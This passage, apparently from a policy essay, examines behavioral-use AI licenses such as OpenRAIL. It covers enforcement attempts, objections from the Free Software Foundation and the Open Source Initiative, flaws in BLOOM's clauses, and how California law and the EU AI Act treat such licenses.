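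In one of the few public attempts at enforcement, Meta sent takedown notices in 2023 against unofficial copies of its Llama model. It used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing copies. Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. The episode is only indirect evidence about RAILs, because Meta objected to unauthorized copying, not harmful use. But it shows how hard it is to recall a popular model, even for a company with Meta's resources.

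The closest lawsuit is over a data license. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes the dispute between Fastcase, which licenses legal data, and Alexi, which uses AI to write legal research memos. The license allowed use for "internal research purposes", and the companies disagree about whether this includes training AI. A ruling would be of limited use to someone who had released a model to the public, because Fastcase dealt directly with Alexi and so knew who the other party to its contract was.

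### Enforcement without a lawsuit

A lawyer at a hospital supplier who sees a ban on medical advice in a model's license may tell the engineers to choose another model, even if the ban would probably fail in court. Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users may obey such restrictions to avoid an expensive lawsuit that they would win. They also cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel bound by contracts that courts would not enforce.

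This kind of deterrence works best on people who are already careful. It will rarely stop someone who makes intimate images in secret, but it can discourage legitimate research. Llama 3.2's terms, for example, prohibit users from circumventing safety measures and make no exception for researchers testing those measures.

Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model under their own terms of service, which people accept when they open an account. The platforms don't need a copyright in the weights to do this. But removal affects only the copy on that platform. People who have already downloaded the model can keep using it or upload it elsewhere.

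### California's revocation rule

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of generative AI to put hidden identifying information in the pictures, video and audio their systems make. Providers must also require licensees, by contract, to preserve this function. Under the original text, reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, a provider that learns a licensee has disabled the function must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The National Law Review reports that providers face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

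These duties began in August 2026 and were revised by a new state law, SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act can now apply to small developers whose systems are publicly accessible in California. SB 1000 also rewrote the obligations concerning licensees, so the 96-hour deadline may no longer apply in its original form.

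A duty to revoke is hard to reconcile with the early OpenRAILs, since the BLOOM and Stable Diffusion licenses both describe their copyright permission as irrevocable. Henderson and Lemley, writing before the Act took effect, doubted that developers could enforce the required license terms and expected little compliance. The original Act was stronger than a private license in one respect, because the licensee's duty to stop came from the statute and did not depend on a copyright in the weights. But the 96-hour period began only when the provider discovered the change, which the publisher of an open-weight model would rarely do.

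## Should developers decide how others may use an open model?

Even if courts enforced every use restriction as written, developers would still need a good reason to impose them. They have one for narrow bans on serious harm to other people. The case for banning use in whole fields, such as medicine, is much weaker because these bans also stop useful work and give the people affected little say. The open source movement rejects both kinds of ban.

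### The freedom to run a program for any purpose

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which the programmer Richard Stallman founded in 1985, holds that users should control the programs they run. It defines free software by four freedoms. The first, "freedom 0", is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. In a 2012 essay, Stallman compared use restrictions to selling pens with conditions on what the buyer may write. He doesn't think a pen's maker should have power over what everyone writes just because someone may use a pen to order the torture of a dissident. Henderson and Lemley give a similar example of a dictionary whose publisher forbids readers to use the words in it in ways the publisher dislikes.

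Another argument against use restrictions is that they are hard to follow when software is combined. An ordinary Linux system contains thousands of programs by different authors. If one author banned use for animal testing and another banned use for gambling, users would have to check every license before starting a task.

The Open Source Definition's rule on fields of endeavor gives business and genetic research as examples of uses that a license may not exclude. The Open Source Initiative explains in its notes that the rule was meant to keep licenses from shutting out commercial users. OpenRAILs are consistent with that aim because they allow commercial use, but they still break the rule.

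The GPL doesn't restrict how people use a program, though some people reply that it restricts users too, as a commenter did under Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. Its conditions apply to people who distribute a program, and they protect the next user's freedom to change it. Someone who only runs a GPL program doesn't have to accept the license.

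The JSON license, which requires that the software be used "for Good, not Evil", shows the trouble one vague restriction can cause. Its author, Douglas Crockford, has said that IBM asked him for an exception because its lawyers could not promise that the company's customers would do no evil. He gave IBM and its "minions" permission to use the software for evil. In 2013 Debian, a version of Linux, replaced the JSON component of the programming language PHP with a rewritten one, and in 2016 the Apache Software Foundation barred its projects from including code under the license. The Free Software Foundation's *Various Licenses and Comments about Them* classes the license as nonfree, even though the clause may be unenforceable. In 2022 Crockford put the Java version of the software in the public domain.

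The clause caused trouble for careful organizations, and there is no sign that it stopped anyone with bad intentions. OpenRAILs avoid its worst fault, vagueness, by listing the particular uses they prohibit.

### Is an OpenRAIL open source?

In 2023, while working on a definition of open source AI, the Open Source Initiative held a webinar, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, with two founders of the RAIL movement, Contractor and McDuff, and the lawyers Luis Villa and Jenny Lee. Some argued that "open source" should keep its meaning and that models with use restrictions needed another name, such as "responsible source". A post on the Initiative's site, *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, asked whether giving up the most permissive licenses was necessary or worth it, and raised the problem of license proliferation.

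The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition 1.0, published in October 2024, requires that everyone be free to use an open source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also release the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data. A model with use restrictions therefore doesn't qualify, no matter how much its developer publishes. When the Initiative tested the definition on existing models, it judged that BLOOM and StarCoder2, the successor to StarCoder, would probably qualify if their legal terms changed.

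The FSF goes further and objects to the licenses on moral grounds. In April 2026 its licensing and compliance manager published a post calling RAILs nonfree and unethical. In the passages that Slashdot quotes, the manager argues that restrictions keep people from using programs for the common good, and that the word "responsible" is misleading marketing. A RAIL does not require the developer to release the training data, the training settings or the source code, so users may have little control over a model with a "responsible" license. The same is true of a model under Apache 2.0. The FSF would rather fight injustice through public support for free software and through strong copyleft licenses.

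In an earlier statement quoted by FOSS Force, the FSF accepted that some nonfree machine learning may have valid moral reasons behind it. Its example was a developer who withholds training data because it contains patients' medical records. The FSF has not extended this exception, which protects patients' privacy, to developers who want to control what users do.

Defenders of OpenRAILs mostly accept that these are not open source licenses, as Muñoz Ferrandis does for BLOOM's. They put OpenRAILs in a separate category between closed and unrestricted release. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) lend some support by arguing that dividing AI into "open" and "closed" is a dangerous oversimplification inherited from open source software. Using a separate category is a good answer to the complaint about names, although the "Open" in OpenRAIL invites confusion. It doesn't answer Stallman's objection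 to the pen maker, which would be the same whatever the license was called.

### Medical advice and false information

Kate Downing, a lawyer who specializes in open source, states her conclusion in the title of her 2023 essay, *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*. A public license has to work for millions of strangers, with nobody available to explain it or grant exceptions. How well it can do this depends on its wording, and two clauses in the BLOOM license give very different results.

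The ban on medical advice has a clear core meaning but covers too much. A charity that uses BLOOM to turn a doctor's instructions into plain French is arguably providing medical advice. So is a teacher who has it write practice cases with sample answers for student nurses. The ban made sense for BLOOM itself, a 2022 model that nobody had shown to be safe for patients. But anyone who trains a derivative on medical data and proves that it works well must still pass the ban on to users.

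The clause on policing and immigration has the same fault. Its examples concern predicting who will commit fraud or other crimes, but its general wording covers any information meant for use in an asylum case. Read literally, it prohibits a refugee's lawyer from using the model to draft a statement.

The clause on false information is much better. *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI* (2022) quotes a sample clause from Contractor and colleagues that would have banned "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda". People disagree about what is propaganda, and a government could call a critical newspaper untrustworthy. BLOOM's clause instead applies only if the information is verifiably false and the user intends to harm others. It doesn't restrict novelists, satirists, or a researcher who writes fake news to test a detector. But a clause this precise misses a lot.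 It doesn't cover propaganda made of carefully chosen facts, or someone who invents celebrity deaths to earn advertising money and wishes nobody harm.

Drafters can reply that laws also use open-ended terms, such as "reasonable care", and that courts make them precise over time. No court has yet done this for a RAIL. McDuff and colleagues propose standard wording, which would help because one ruling could then settle the meaning of many licenses. It would not fix the medical clause, which is too broad. BigCode's later version, which lets a model assist professionals, is a better solution.

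### Whom the clauses deter

A commentary in Fortune (2023) argues that people who ignore the law are unlikely to obey a license. If careful organizations do obey the license, its restrictions mainly burden people who would not have done harm.

A license can be useful even if some people ignore it, just as laws are. A business that sells fake nudes could lose its bank account and website, so an enforceable license would give it another reason to stop. But many OpenRAIL clauses forbid things that are already illegal in most places, such as defamation and exploiting minors, and in those cases a license adds little to the threat of prosecution. It adds most when it forbids a legal use, which is also when people have the best reason to ask why a developer should decide.

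### Private rules for the public

Henderson and Lemley think statutes are a better way than "private fiat" to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. Voters can remove a legislature that bans too much, and in many countries courts can strike down its laws. Users of BLOOM have no such power over BigScience, and the license applies in countries whose people had no part in it.

Henderson and Lemley also worry that officials will mistake license terms for real protection. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether open models could harm equity in areas such as health care, housing and criminal justice. Meta answered in part that Llama 2's terms prohibit certain high-risk uses. If officials accept this kind of answer, they may rely on a company's contract instead of writing a law.

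Developers can reply that they are only setting terms for their own work and that nobody has to use it. More than a thousand researchers from many countries took part in BigScience, so its license was not one company's decision. A government could also supply some of the missing accountability. The same US agency considered a system in which officials would review and approve a model's license before the model was released. This review would give the rules public backing, but developers would need an official's approval to publish, which few supporters of open models would welcome.

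A related complaint is that most users can't negotiate the terms. A large company may be able to get a separate agreement from a licensor, but a student or a small clinic has to accept the standard license. The same is true of nearly all software, including closed AI services, whose providers can change their terms or cut off a customer. Someone who dislikes BLOOM's restrictions can also choose one of the many models without any. This is a good reply as long as comparable unrestricted models exist, but it was less convincing in late 2022, when Stable Diffusion was by far the best-known image generator that people could download.

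### Why developers might be entitled to set limits

The oldest argument for the licenses is that legislation is slow, which has proved partly true. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, three years after Stable Diffusion was released. This delay supports using restrictions as a stopgap. However, OpenRAILs have no expiry date, so a clause remains in force after a legislature has acted, even if the legislature decided to allow what the clause forbids.

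Developers may also know better than any legislature where their model fails. Muñoz Ferrandis suggests basing the restrictions on the model card, a document much like the factsheets that Contractor and colleagues used. There are precedents in ordinary software, such as the Java license, which for years stated that Java was not intended for operating nuclear facilities. The argument from developers' knowledge supports restrictions by a developer who tested a model and found a defect, although a clear warning would often be enough. It does little to justify a standard list that thousands of uploaders attach to models with different defects. Developers' technical knowledge also gives them no special insight into policing or asylum policy.

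The moral argument is that people may refuse to contribute to harm. A programmer who thinks predictive policing is unjust has a reason not to help the police do it, even if the police can easily get another model. Some programmers turned this into a movement called Ethical Source. Coraline Ada Ehmke, who wrote the Hippocratic License, founded an organization for it in 2020. The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'* says that the movement wants to "empower developers" and that few projects have adopted its licenses. The essay *What's wrong with ethical software licensing?* takes the same side and criticizes freedom 0 itself. It argues that "free speech" too often means freedom to harass people and spread hateful propaganda, and that the same could happen to free software.

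This argument doesn't depend on the clauses preventing much harm. Its weak point is the step from refusing to help to controlling what others do. Since developers don't have to publish a model, they may seem free to publish it on any terms. Henderson and Lemley call this a common instinct among people who think in terms of physical property. People who think in terms of information are more likely to feel that nobody can control what they do not own. Even someone who shares the first instinct might apply it only to people who get the model directly from the developer, but an OpenRAIL also binds people who get a heavily modified version from someone else years later.

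Some developers may only want to express disapproval of certain uses. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, wonders how much of the license's language is meant to express ethical concern and how much to act against unethical uses. A developer who only wants to express concern can put a request in the model card, which would make the same point without leading users such as hospitals to consult their lawyers.

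### What governments accept

McDuff and colleagues report that the French government's PEReN, a center of expertise on digital regulation, prefers models that are highly open but have a "license which does not allow unethical usage". This preference is not legally binding, and the phrase leaves unclear who decides what is unethical.

The EU AI Act matters more because it exempts providers of free and open-source models from some obligations. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions do not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which are generally the most powerful ones.

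The Act does not define open source AI, as CNIL's *In-depth analysis open source practices in artificial intelligence* (2024) points out. It refers only to licenses that let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap with examples of what a license may contain.

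| License term | Exemption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research or noncommercial use only | Lost | ResearchRAIL |
| No redistribution | Lost | A license for in-house use only |
| Extra license above a number of users | Lost | Llama, above 700 million monthly users |
| Separate commercial license for certain uses | Lost | A paid license for medical products |
| Credit to the author | Kept | MIT, Apache 2.0 |
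| Same or comparable terms for copies and derivatives | Kept | Copyleft, and probably the OpenRAIL pass-on requirement |
| Safety restrictions on use | Kept if they meet the conditions below | Probably a ban on exploiting minors |

The last row departs from the Open Source Definition. Under the guidelines, a license must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may include specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) also notes. The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular users. An OpenRAIL can therefore qualify for the exemption even though the Open Source Initiative would not call it open source.

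Whether a particular OpenRAIL qualifies is less certain, because the guidelines give no examples of acceptable safety terms. BLOOM's total ban on medical advice may be disproportionate, while BigCode's narrower clause is more likely to qualify. Another passage in the guidelines says that a license should allow use without restrictions except those on attribution and redistribution, and a strict reader could cite it against every behavioral-use clause. The more specific passage on safety terms probably prevails, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

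The exemption also depends on how the developer distributes the model. The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and may not charge for access. Collecting personal data in return for access counts as charging, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure. A developer may check users' identities for safety reasons, but would lose the exemption by collecting their details for marketing, whatever the license said.

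Most hobbyists don't need the exemption. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on botanical prints takes a tiny fraction of that.
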